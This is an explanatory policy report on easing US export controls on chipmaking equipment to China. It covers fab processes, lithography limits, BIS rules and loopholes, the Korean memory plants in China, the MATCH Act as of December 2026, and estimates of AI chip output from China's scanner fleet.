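# Relaxing US restrictions on semiconductor manufacturing equipment and the risks to the US chip supply chain

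## What chipmaking tools are and what easing their import into China means

Chipmaking tools, which laws and government reports call semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), are the machines that turn blank silicon discs into working chips. China buys most of its more capable tools from companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Since 2018 the three governments have, one after another, limited what those companies may sell there. These limits are called tool controls. Easing them means letting more machines, spare parts or repair work reach Chinese factories through a changed rule, a licence, an exemption or a suspension.

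The argument over the tools is mostly about artificial intelligence. The US also has chip controls, which restrict sales to China of finished AI accelerators, the chip modules that train and run AI models. A country with the right tools can make these chips itself. McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official who wants tighter limits, argued in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that the US can regulate chip sales to China only as long as China cannot make such chips.

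### One wafer's way through the fab

A fab, or fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the think tank IAPS. Most of those steps belong to a loop that repeats for each layer of the chip.

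The loop begins with deposition, in which a tool lays a thin film of material over the wafer. The most precise of these tools build the film one atomic layer at a time. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography scanner then projects the circuit pattern from a patterned plate onto the resist, and a developer washes part of the resist away, leaving a stencil. Next, an etching tool removes the film wherever the stencil doesn't cover it, usually with plasma, an ionised gas. The etching has to stop at the right atomic layer across billions of features. Cleaning tools remove the leftover resist and residue, and inspection tools look for defects and measure whether the new layer lines up with the one below. In some rounds, an ion implanter also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

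After the last layer, the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits. A saw cuts them apart, and each piece is a die. Some dies do not work, and the yield is the share that do. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its dies work, so yield has a large effect on output. If a wafer holds 60 large dies, a fab with an 80% yield gets 48 working dies from it, while a fab with a 40% yield gets 24 from the same machines in the same time.

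A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced process that fits more transistors in the same area, though the number no longer matches the size of any one feature on the chip. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of the tool industry by the House Select Committee on the CCP, treats it as a rough guide to a chip's sophistication and puts today's best logic chips at 3 nm. Definitions of advanced and older chips vary. US export rules count logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below as advanced. "Mature" chips are usually those made at 28 nm or older nodes, which go into cars, appliances and weapons. The Select Committee calls chips above 16 nm and up to 40 nm "foundational" and only those above 40 nm "legacy", so its figures for legacy chips are not directly comparable with other sources' figures for mature chips.

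### Lithography and the limits of older scanners

The scanner determines how fine a pattern a fab can print. The most advanced type is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and ASML has never sold one to China. According to McGuire, the machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin. Each droplet becomes a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which a chain of mirrors carries to the wafer. The machine has more than 100,000 parts. An older type, the immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanner, uses lenses, with a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. China can still buy some immersion models, and its chipmakers use them for their best chips.

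The narrowest repeating line that a DUV or EUV scanner can print in one exposure is about k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a process factor that physically cannot go below 0.25. Immersion DUV scanners use 193 nm light and reach an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nm. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light, usually with an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nm. In practice, fabs print lines somewhat wider than these limits.

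A fab without EUV can still use multi-patterning to make features smaller than a single DUV exposure can print. Multi-patterning splits one layer's fine pattern across several exposures. A related technique uses deposition and etching to form two lines from each printed one. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses multi-patterning on its DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Every extra pass takes scanner time, requires more deposition, etching and inspection, and has to line up with the previous pass to within a few nanometres.

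Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* put the yield from this approach at only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. That figure is rough, because the insiders are unnamed and yields change as a fab gains experience. The method also seems to have a limit. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the paper that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their features any further with the tools they have, and McGuire had testified a year earlier that China still could not make chips at 5 nm or below without EUV.

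Multi-patterning takes up etching and deposition capacity as well as scanner time, so easing restrictions on etching and deposition tools can increase the number of advanced chips a Chinese fab makes, even if the restrictions on lithography tools stay in place.

### From die to AI accelerator

An AI accelerator needs memory as well as a processor die. The processor needs a constant flow of data, which ordinary memory chips on a circuit board cannot deliver fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor. Memory dies are also made in fabs, by the same loop of deposition, lithography and etching, so tool controls affect memory makers as well as processor makers.

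Advanced packaging uses its own set of tools to join processor dies and memory stacks into one module with very dense wiring between them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for designers such as Nvidia, calls its main packaging method CoWoS. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, placed China-wide limits on advanced packaging tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Research Service also notes that packaging can weaken the controls, because a firm that cannot make one advanced chip may combine several less advanced ones in a module and recover part of the performance.

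A shortage at any one stage limits the output of finished modules. A country with plenty of processor dies but too little HBM cannot use all of its dies, so more scanners would not help it much.

### Who makes the tools, and what they cost

Five companies dominate the trade.

| Company | Home country | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Most types, except lithography scanners and the machines that coat and develop resist |
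| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography, with about 83% of that market |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating and developing, etching, deposition, cleaning |

The Select Committee estimates that the five firms together hold 80–85% of the world market. McGuire cites this estimate and puts their share at 100% in advanced lithography, etching and deposition. In lithography, the Japanese firms Canon and Nikon compete with ASML mainly at older nodes. The whole market came to $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, and ASML took $27.5 billion of it.

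Chinese toolmakers are growing from a low base. They had 3.2% of the world market and 14% of their home market in 2023, and Bernstein estimates that their share at home has passed 25% in 2026. But sales are a poor measure of what their tools can do. McGuire judged in late 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a node that first reached the market in 2004. IAPS finds that Chinese tools have matched foreign ones only in simpler work such as packaging and testing.

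Tools account for 70–80% of the cost of building an advanced fab. IAPS puts the total cost at $10–20 billion, which would mean $7–16 billion for tools, while the Select Committee describes fabs that now cost tens of billions. A single tool costs from $5–10 million up to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner. A government that has the money and land for an advanced fab still can't build one without access to these tools.

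Fabs depend on the toolmakers for parts, repairs and upgrades for as long as a machine runs. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners working without ASML's engineers, who still service them. A proposal that covers only servicing may therefore help Chinese chip output considerably, even if China imports no new machines.

### Export limits on China and import rules in the United States

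"Restrictions on chipmaking tools" can mean either of two things, and they pull on different factories.

The tool controls are export rules that limit China's imports by restricting sellers. Applied Materials needs a US licence, ASML a Dutch one and Tokyo Electron a Japanese one for the machines and customers that each government controls. Washington also claims authority over some foreign-made tools that rely on US technology, although key allies had an exemption when McGuire testified. The United States can therefore ease only its own controls. American firms make none of the advanced scanners, so a looser US rule would mainly release etching, deposition and inspection tools, along with American parts and servicing. If Washington newly permitted the sale of an ASML scanner, the Dutch government would still have to agree.

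In early December 2026, US policy was moving toward tighter controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had cleared the MATCH Act for attachment to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would press allies to match US tool controls. According to the Hindustan Times, it would cover most of the DUV machines that China can still buy and give allies eight months to comply. Congress had not yet passed it. A return to the limits of mid-2026 could soon count as an easing, so the effect of a proposal to ease controls depends on which version of the rules its sponsors have in mind.

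The other set of rules covers tools imported into the United States, which are bought by fabs there. In January 2026 President Trump signed a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It adopts the Commerce Secretary's finding that imports of chips and chipmaking tools threaten national security because the country cannot produce enough of either. The finding singles out advanced lithography and etching tools. The resulting 25% duty covers only certain advanced computing chips, with many exemptions, including one for chips used in US data centres. It does not apply to tools, but the proclamation keeps significant tariffs on them as an option.

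That option was still open at the end of November. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised a "targeted" chip tariff that would exempt companies that produce in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Washington had still not published the broader rates by late November, according to the Taiwanese news report *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, from 聯合新聞網. A separate round of proposed tariffs on 14 economies exempts most chipmaking tools, including the ASML scanners that TSMC imports for its American fabs, though Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* reports that some parts for chip-testing equipment would be covered. The final decision on that round is due by 11 March 2027.

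The cost figures above explain the caution about taxing tools. If tools make up 70–80% of a fab's cost, a 10% duty on all of them would add 7–8% to the price of the fab. The real figure would be lower because American fabs buy many tools at home, but they cannot simply buy all of them there. Tom's Hardware's *Trump's tariffs on chipmaking tools could make U.S.-made processors more expensive*, written about an earlier round of duties, explains that replacing a particular Tokyo Electron machine in a production line with another maker's is slow and extremely complicated.

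Some import proposals concern China directly. The *Chip EQUIP Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, would prohibit purchases of certain tools from "foreign entities of concern". Wang and Chang report in *US moves to bar CHIPS Act recipients from purchasing Chinese chipmaking equipment* that the ban would apply for ten years to companies that take federal chip subsidies. The Select Committee proposes tariffs on Chinese tools, with an exemption for allied ones, partly to help toolmakers find new customers in America as the Chinese market closes to them. Relaxing rules of this kind would change what American fabs pay and whom they may buy from, but it would not increase tool exports to China.

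A person judging a proposal to ease the tool controls has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. Which rule would it change, which government controls that rule, and which tools, parts or services would the change release?
2. How many more AI chips could China make with any additional lithography machines?
3. Would something else, such as HBM, packaging or yield, hold Chinese output down anyway?
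4. How would the easing work alongside the chip controls?
5. What would the toolmakers gain, and would the gain help them stay ahead?
6. How far does the US chip supply depend on Taiwan and TSMC, and would the easing alter that?
7. How exposed is the United States to Chinese minerals and mature chips, and to the price of imported tools?
8. What conditions should come with the easing, and what would show that it was going wrong?

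## Finding which rule a proposal would change

US tool controls consist of several overlapping rules, and a sale needs a licence if any one of them covers it. Repealing one rule therefore frees only the sales that no other rule covers. For example, if SMIC orders an American etching machine for its most advanced fab, one rule covers the machine and another covers the buyer. If Washington repealed only the rule about the machine, SMIC still could not buy it, but a Chinese fab that makes chips for washing machines could.

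A company can still export equipment that requires a licence if BIS approves its application under the review standard set out in the rules. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the result open. Relaxing the review standard can allow as many exports as shortening the list of controlled equipment, and the change is easier to miss in a proposal.

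### Which fabs count as advanced

Several of the rules depend on whether a fab makes "advanced-node" chips. The threshold for logic chips is 14 or 16 nm, and McGuire gave two more for memory chips in November 2025. DRAM, the working memory in computers, counts as advanced if its half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines) is 18 nm or less. NAND flash, which keeps its data when the power is off, counts as advanced if it has 144 or more stacked layers.

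The two memory figures need checking against section 772.1 of the Export Administration Regulations, which contains the legal definition. BIS changed the DRAM definition in December 2024. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the new criteria account for three-dimensional stacking and other ways of increasing memory density, so 18 nm is at best a shorthand. For NAND, a separate rule on federal chip subsidies in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, sets the threshold at 128 layers, so a fab that makes 136-layer NAND would count as advanced under one figure but not the other.

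There is little sign that the thresholds have changed since December 2024. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a June 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, found no substantive update to the chip and tool controls after that month.

### What each rule blocks

The broadest rule applies to every buyer in China. It covers specific machines needed for advanced chip production and sophisticated components made specially for them. BIS classifies the machines mainly under codes 3B001 and 3B002 of its control list.

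Some tools fall under a looser tier of controls below 3B001. In December 2024 BIS moved some tools from 3B001 into a new code, 3B993. It also created 3B994 for tools that can support advanced production but do not warrant the strictest controls, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2024). Tools in this tier, which McGuire says include DUV lithography machines, need a licence only for certain Chinese fabs. Moving a machine from 3B001 to 3B993 would therefore let China's mature fabs buy it without a licence, while the restricted fabs would still need one.

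The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls tools by end use, meaning what the buyer will do with them. *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however basic, if the seller knows it will help make chips at a Chinese site that produces advanced ones. This requirement creates the near-total ban on American tools for advanced fabs. If the seller cannot tell what the site makes, it still needs a licence for chipmaking tools, materials, software and technology. Deleting that clause would give sellers a reason not to find out what the site makes. The advanced-fab provisions do not cover assembly, testing or packaging that leaves the chip's level of technology unchanged.

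For these end uses, BIS presumes denial if the buyer is headquartered in China, and approval if the buyer is headquartered in the United States or a close partner country and is not majority-owned by a Chinese company. BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign machine does the same job and needs no licence under the rule. Loose allied rules can therefore lead BIS to treat American applications more leniently, even if the US rule stays the same.

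The Entity List restricts exports to named companies. It has covered Huawei since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and YMTC, a large Chinese NAND maker, since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. CXMT, which makes DRAM, was not on it when McGuire testified. Some listed fabs have a Footnote 5 designation, which extends US controls to certain foreign-made tools. Delisting such a fab might free those tools from US control, but American tools would stay blocked if the fab still made advanced chips. This is because the end-use rule, which leaves Footnote 5 fabs to the Entity List, would apply again as soon as the fab was delisted.

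Another rule restricts people rather than goods, limiting what "US persons" may do to support advanced chipmaking in China. American companies responded by stopping all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs. If Washington lifted only this rule, the engineers could go back, but they would still need licences for the American parts they brought.

Two of these rules apply to parts for Chinese toolmakers. Commerce has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, and the end-use rule requires a licence for any item on the control list that will help develop or produce chipmaking tools in China, including an item that first goes into a foreign-made component. Easing the controls on these parts would help Chinese toolmakers build better machines, which the US government would struggle to keep from Chinese fabs later, although no fab would get a new machine straight away.

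The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) carries the controls over to machines made abroad. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency set out two versions for chipmaking tools. One covers tools on the country-wide list that are going anywhere in China. The other covers a longer list of tools going to Footnote 5 fabs. A foreign machine can fall under either version in three ways:

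- The machine is a direct product of certain US technology or software.
- The plant that made the machine, or a major component of that plant, is such a product.
- The machine contains something, such as a chip, that came from a plant of that kind.

BIS presumes that every chip meets the third test, because fabs everywhere use American tools. The rule can therefore cover a scanner that contains a single chip. McGuire considers the rule almost impossible to design around.

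The FDPR exempts tools from 33 countries, including the most important ones, the Netherlands and Japan. BIS explained that these governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the authority to control the key tools themselves. But a Dutch or Japanese company still needs a US licence to ship a 3B993 tool to a Footnote 5 fab from a third country outside a group of close partners.

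Repealing the FDPR would change nothing for a scanner that ASML ships from the Netherlands. Before December 2024, according to McGuire, overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers could sell certain machines to listed fabs without a licence. A repeal would reopen that route. This would probably have some effect, since American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs in the three months after BIS closed it.

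### Where Dutch and Japanese rules are looser

The Dutch and Japanese country-wide lists largely match the American one. The main exception, according to McGuire, is that both governments still allow some DUV scanner exports to China.

The gap is wider at the advanced fabs. Washington blocks all American tools there, while the allies block only certain advanced ones, so a Japanese company can still supply simpler equipment to a fab that no American company may sell to. Allied engineers can also keep working inside these fabs. McGuire found allied staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities, and ChinaTalk reported in June 2026 that both allied governments still let their companies service tools in Chinese fabs, even tools the companies could no longer sell there.

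Allied companies are also allowed to sell parts to Chinese toolmakers, except components made specially for machines under country-wide control. Toolmakers often design machines to accept competing suppliers' subsystems, so a Chinese firm that loses its American supplier may find a Japanese one.

According to House Select Committee figures that McGuire cites, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers that were off limits to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%. That fits his claim that allied firms took over business the Americans had lost, but it doesn't prove that all of the extra revenue was lost American business, since the restricted fabs may have been expanding faster than the rest.

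These gaps affect how much a US easing would add. If a fab already buys Japanese cleaning tools, letting it buy American ones may mostly shift orders from Japanese to American suppliers. If no allied company sells an equivalent, or if the American tool is clearly better, the fab gains something it could not get before.

### Five ways to ease a control

An easing need not repeal anything. The table shows who would gain access under each kind.

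| Kind of easing | Example | Who could then buy what |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool from a list | BIS moves a deposition tool from 3B001 to 3B993 | Mature fabs across China could buy that tool. Restricted fabs still could not. |
| Softer licence review | Case-by-case review replaces a presumption of denial | Any customer whose application BIS approves, possibly including an advanced fab, could buy the tools on its licence. |
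| Exemption for named plants | Open-ended permission for SK Hynix's plant in Dalian | The named plants could buy American tools without a licence for each shipment. |
| Suspended rule | BIS holds back the Affiliates Rule | Unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies could buy what other unlisted Chinese firms may buy. |
| Weak enforcement | BIS has too few staff to trace where machines end up | Nobody gains a legal right to buy. Front companies could still obtain tools and pass them to listed fabs. |

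Some companies on the Entity List already face softer license review than others. SMIC Tianjin and XMC, a subsidiary of YMTC, are both listed but have a more permissive licensing policy than their parents, which McGuire says lets them keep receiving equipment. The licensing policy in a company's entry therefore matters as much as whether the company is listed.

Enforcement is harder to judge from outside. Five fabs under comprehensive US controls, including SMIC Beijing and YMTC, were among the thirty largest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker in 2022–2024. This is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of smuggling, because the rules were still changing in those years and allied firms could lawfully sell these fabs many tools. McGuire wants more money for BIS enforcement and notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations sought it.

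### The Korean memory plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, run large plants in China. They and TSMC used to have validated end-user status, which let them bring American tools into their Chinese plants without separate permission for each shipment. Washington ended that status at the close of 2025. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports that Washington then gave the two Korean companies annual licences for 2026. The change tightened the restrictions, and a proposal to restore the old status would now relax them for named plants.

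The annual licences set quantity limits and do not cover tools for upgrading technology or expanding capacity, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). SK Hynix has applied to fill an empty cleanroom at its NAND site in Dalian with American tools, and argues that this is not an expansion because the building already exists. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, has held that the US will not allow more American tools into China to upgrade or expand capacity. Kessler's reading seems the better one for a control that aims to limit capacity, because filling the cleanroom would raise output.

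The dispute has grown because SK Hynix has linked it to investment in the US. Its US subsidiary Solidigm plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York State, and the company wants to fund them partly with earnings from an expanded Dalian plant. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) sees a wider conflict, in that Washington wants these companies to invest in the US while it burdens the Chinese business that helps fund that investment. An exemption for Dalian would add little directly to China's output of AI accelerators, because NAND is storage, not high-bandwidth memory. It would, however, leave more American tools in China, though in a foreign-owned plant.

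The licences for 2027 were still undecided in early November. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report, describes separate talks on next year's licence to keep the Dalian plant running and on the expansion. Commerce had neither approved nor formally refused the expansion after nearly ten meetings with Solidigm executives since late August. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional advisory commission on China, told Reuters that none of it would go ahead without White House approval. A permit of this kind can therefore become leverage in an investment deal.

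Calling the licences "upkeep only" also slightly oversimplifies them. In August 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 to upgrade existing lines. Two months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant relayed a Reuters report that the upgrades would let the plants make more advanced memory (*Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов*, 2026). Samsung confirmed its modernisation and said it was working closely with Washington.

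There are at least two possible explanations for how a plant could advance under a maintenance licence that bars upgrades. The companies may be using Japanese or other foreign tools for the new steps, or BIS may accept a better machine as the replacement for a worn-out one. Anyone who proposes an "upkeep" exemption should therefore say whether a replacement may outperform the machine it replaces, and how BIS would check.

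The Korean case also shows how far practice can depart from the published standard. The end-use rule presumes approval for buyers headquartered in close partner countries, including South Korea, but Kessler has still refused to allow expansion. Officials could also ease restrictions without changing the published rule, by approving requests they now refuse.

### The suspended Affiliates Rule

The Entity List restricts companies by name, so a listed company can get around it by setting up a new one. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any firm at least 50% owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)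 extended it to 10 January 2027.

Suppose a listed chipmaker owns 60% of a new fab that makes 40 nm chips, and the fab itself is not on the list. Under the Affiliates Rule, an American toolmaker would have to treat the fab like its parent and apply for a licence. While the rule is suspended, the toolmaker can sell the fab any tool that other mature Chinese fabs may buy. If the fab secretly made 14 nm chips, the end-use rule would still apply, but only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, about them. The Affiliates Rule depends on ownership instead, which avoids the difficult question of what the seller knew about the fab's production.

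McGuire's examples suggest that this matters. He lists new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are publicly 28 nm projects but, in his view, are pushing well below that. Some unlisted fabs with ties to Huawei stand across the street from listed ones, which would make it easy to move machines between them. The 50% rule would miss some of these cases, though, such as a front company with hidden owners or one in which the listed firm holds 49%. It also adds no restrictions on the subsidiaries of a company that is not itself listed, such as CXMT in late 2025.

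If nobody acts, the rule returns in January and the controls tighten. A further extension would therefore ease the controls that the law already provides for after 10 January, even though it would leave present access unchanged. BIS can decide quickly because export rules of this kind do not require advance notice or public comment. BIS published the November extension in final form on the day it took effect.

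### The MATCH Act

The executive branch controls everything described so far. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would put part of it into statute and try to close the gaps in allied controls. Members of both chambers introduced the act in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's version had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, including Democratic leader Chuck Schumer.

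The original bill had two main parts. It would ban the sale of certain "chokepoint" tools to anyone in China, and it would restrict nearly all supplies to the facilities of five named companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. The chokepoint tools were immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etchers, which work on very cold wafers. An amendment removed the etchers. According to Tom's Hardware, that left only the scanners, including ASML's NXT:2000i class and a Nikon model, under the country-wide ban.

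The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version that went before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sets up a yearly review to identify chokepoint tools and key Chinese fabs. The review must consider whether China or another "country of concern" makes comparable equipment in high volume. It must also consider components, including DUV light sources and electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. The act's reach could therefore grow or shrink after it passes.

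#### The deadlines

Sources differ on how long the allies would have. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, gives 150 days for both chambers' bills, and ChinaTalk gave the same number in June. The House substitute allows 240 days, with one possible extension of up to 60. The Hindustan Times' more recent account gives eight months, which matches the 240 days. If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 28 August, or 27 October with the full extension. Chinese fabs could use the extra months to stockpile scanners, a risk acknowledged in the House text.

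ChinaTalk found the House and Senate versions identical in substance apart from the deadline. The Senate version emphasizes incentives for allies more than the House version, which would more readily force them to comply.

If an ally has not matched US controls by the deadline, the House text requires Commerce to extend US controls to that country's tools. Commerce could do so by claiming jurisdiction over the tools, removing existing exemptions, or restricting the use of American components that the tools need. Once an ally complies, Washington may lift these measures for that country's exports. If Washington later finds that the ally, such as the Netherlands, has materially weakened its own rules, it must restore the measures within 60 days of the finding.

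#### Servicing and the room left for easing

The act has become milder on servicing. According to Eastland, earlier provisions would have barred companies such as ASML from maintaining restricted scanners already in China. These companies would now need US permission. How much milder this is depends on the review standard. The April U.S. House of Representatives substitute already required a licence for servicing, and officials were expected to judge those applications by the same presumption of denial as sales. If the final act keeps that standard, ASML may seldom get permission.

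ChinaTalk also found the language on parts vague. The lasers in ASML's scanners come from suppliers such as Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. The bill left unclear whether these suppliers could keep delivering when ASML's staff were barred from working on the machine. The review of DUV light sources might settle this. ChinaTalk expected the administration to enforce only the bare minimum, in which case some supply would probably continue.

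The largest change for someone proposing an easing is that the president could no longer drop these controls alone. A proposal to remove immersion scanners from control altogether would probably need a new act of Congress, whereas today it would need only a Dutch decision. The House text expires after five years and lets officials grant licences, so ChinaTalk's description of the result as almost immutable is too strong for that text.

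#### Objections from allies and China

The Dutch government opposes the bill, which would force US allies to restrict sales and maintenance. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers in Brussels on 30 November 2026, according to 이 (2026), *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발*, a Korean report that cites Politico. Their support makes voluntary Dutch compliance within a few months look less likely, and it raises the odds that Washington will have to choose between using the FDPR against an ally and letting the deadline pass without much effect.

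South Korea has mixed interests. Tighter rules could hinder production and process changes at Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants. They could also slow the Korean firms' Chinese rivals, CXMT and YMTC, as *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) points out. Beijing objected more broadly, denouncing the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

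#### Where the act stood on 5 December 2026

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). In July its supporters moved to add it, along with two bills on AI chips, to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November all three chip measures were in amendments to the Senate's draft (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*).

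On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the combined defence package. Eastland's sources expected the package within days and described the changes to the bills as minimal. Until its text is public, the allied deadline and the standard for servicing licences remain uncertain, and a proposal that depends on either needs checking against the final wording.

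## Estimating how many AI chips more lithography machines would yield

If China gets more lithography scanners, it can pattern more wafers. Four calculations turn that into an upper limit on AI chips:

1. Wafers = scanners × wafers per hour × hours in use ÷ exposures per wafer
2. Working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield
3. Accelerators = working dies ÷ dies per accelerator
4. Compute = accelerators × performance of each accelerator

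A scanner's "wafers per hour" rating measures exposures. A scanner rated at 275 wafers per hour prints one pattern on 275 wafers in that time, and each wafer must return for every later layer. An estimate of chip output based on this rating is an upper limit because it assumes that etching machines, memory supply and packaging lines keep up with the scanners.

### The size of China's fleet

An estimate reported by the Hindustan Times in December 2026 puts at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, up from fewer than half that number at the end of 2023. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein (2026), counts 350 advanced scanners, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives more than 300 ASML systems. These figures probably cover only immersion scanners. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines of all types in 2024 alone, so a count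 of every DUV machine in China would be much higher.

China's fleet of immersion scanners grew quickly after the first controls. McGuire testified that China bought 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also estimates about 90 for 2024. It multiplies ASML's 129 immersion shipments that year by a Chinese share of 70%. If the 70% is a share of revenue rather than machines, the true count could differ slightly.

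Fabs use many of these scanners to make memory and 28 nm chips rather than AI processors. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion.

### From scanners to wafers

The American Enterprise Institute gives most of the inputs for the first calculation. The scanners China bought in 2024 can expose 275–330 wafers an hour. At 275 an hour, one scanner running nonstop would make 275 × 8,760 = 2.4 million wafer passes a year, and 90 scanners would make about 217 million.

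A modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. A fab without EUV has to expose about a dozen of the layers two to four times each. If those 12 layers take three exposures each and the other 68 take one, a wafer needs 68 + 36 = 104 passes through a lithography machine. Dividing 217 million passes by 104 gives about 2.1 million wafers a year. The total would be 2.4 million if the 12 layers took two exposures each, and 1.9 million if they took four.

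Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the same 90 machines could sustain "several million" wafers, which is more than their inputs support if every step uses an immersion scanner. The estimate holds if fabs print the coarser layers on older, dry scanners, as they commonly do. If only the dozen critical layers needed immersion, each wafer would take about 36 immersion passes, and the 90 machines could handle 6 million wafers. The lower figure of about 2 million is safer because it doesn't depend on how many dry scanners are available.

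Real output is lower than either figure because scanners stop for maintenance, wait for wafers and sometimes repeat failed exposures. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% utilisation in the second quarter of 2026. That figure is a poor guide to how many hours the scanners run, because it compares SMIC's wafer output with its stated capacity, which already allows for downtime. If the scanners run 70% of the time, the 90 machines can pattern about 1.5 million wafers a year.

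### From wafers to working dies

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer:

Dies per wafer ≈ πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, which is 300 mm in advanced fabs, and A is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The formula ignores the narrow gaps where the saw cuts, so it slightly overstates the number of dies.

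According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, and its main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. A wafer therefore holds about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones.

Yield also falls as dies get larger, because defects land more or less at random and a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives an example in which a 137 mm² phone processor yields 70%. At the same defect density, yield would be about 35% for the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die and about 18% for the 910C's 665 mm² die. A wafer would then give about 50 working dies for the Ascend 950 but only 14 for the 910C. This is probably why Huawei moved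 to smaller dies as it came to rely more on SMIC.

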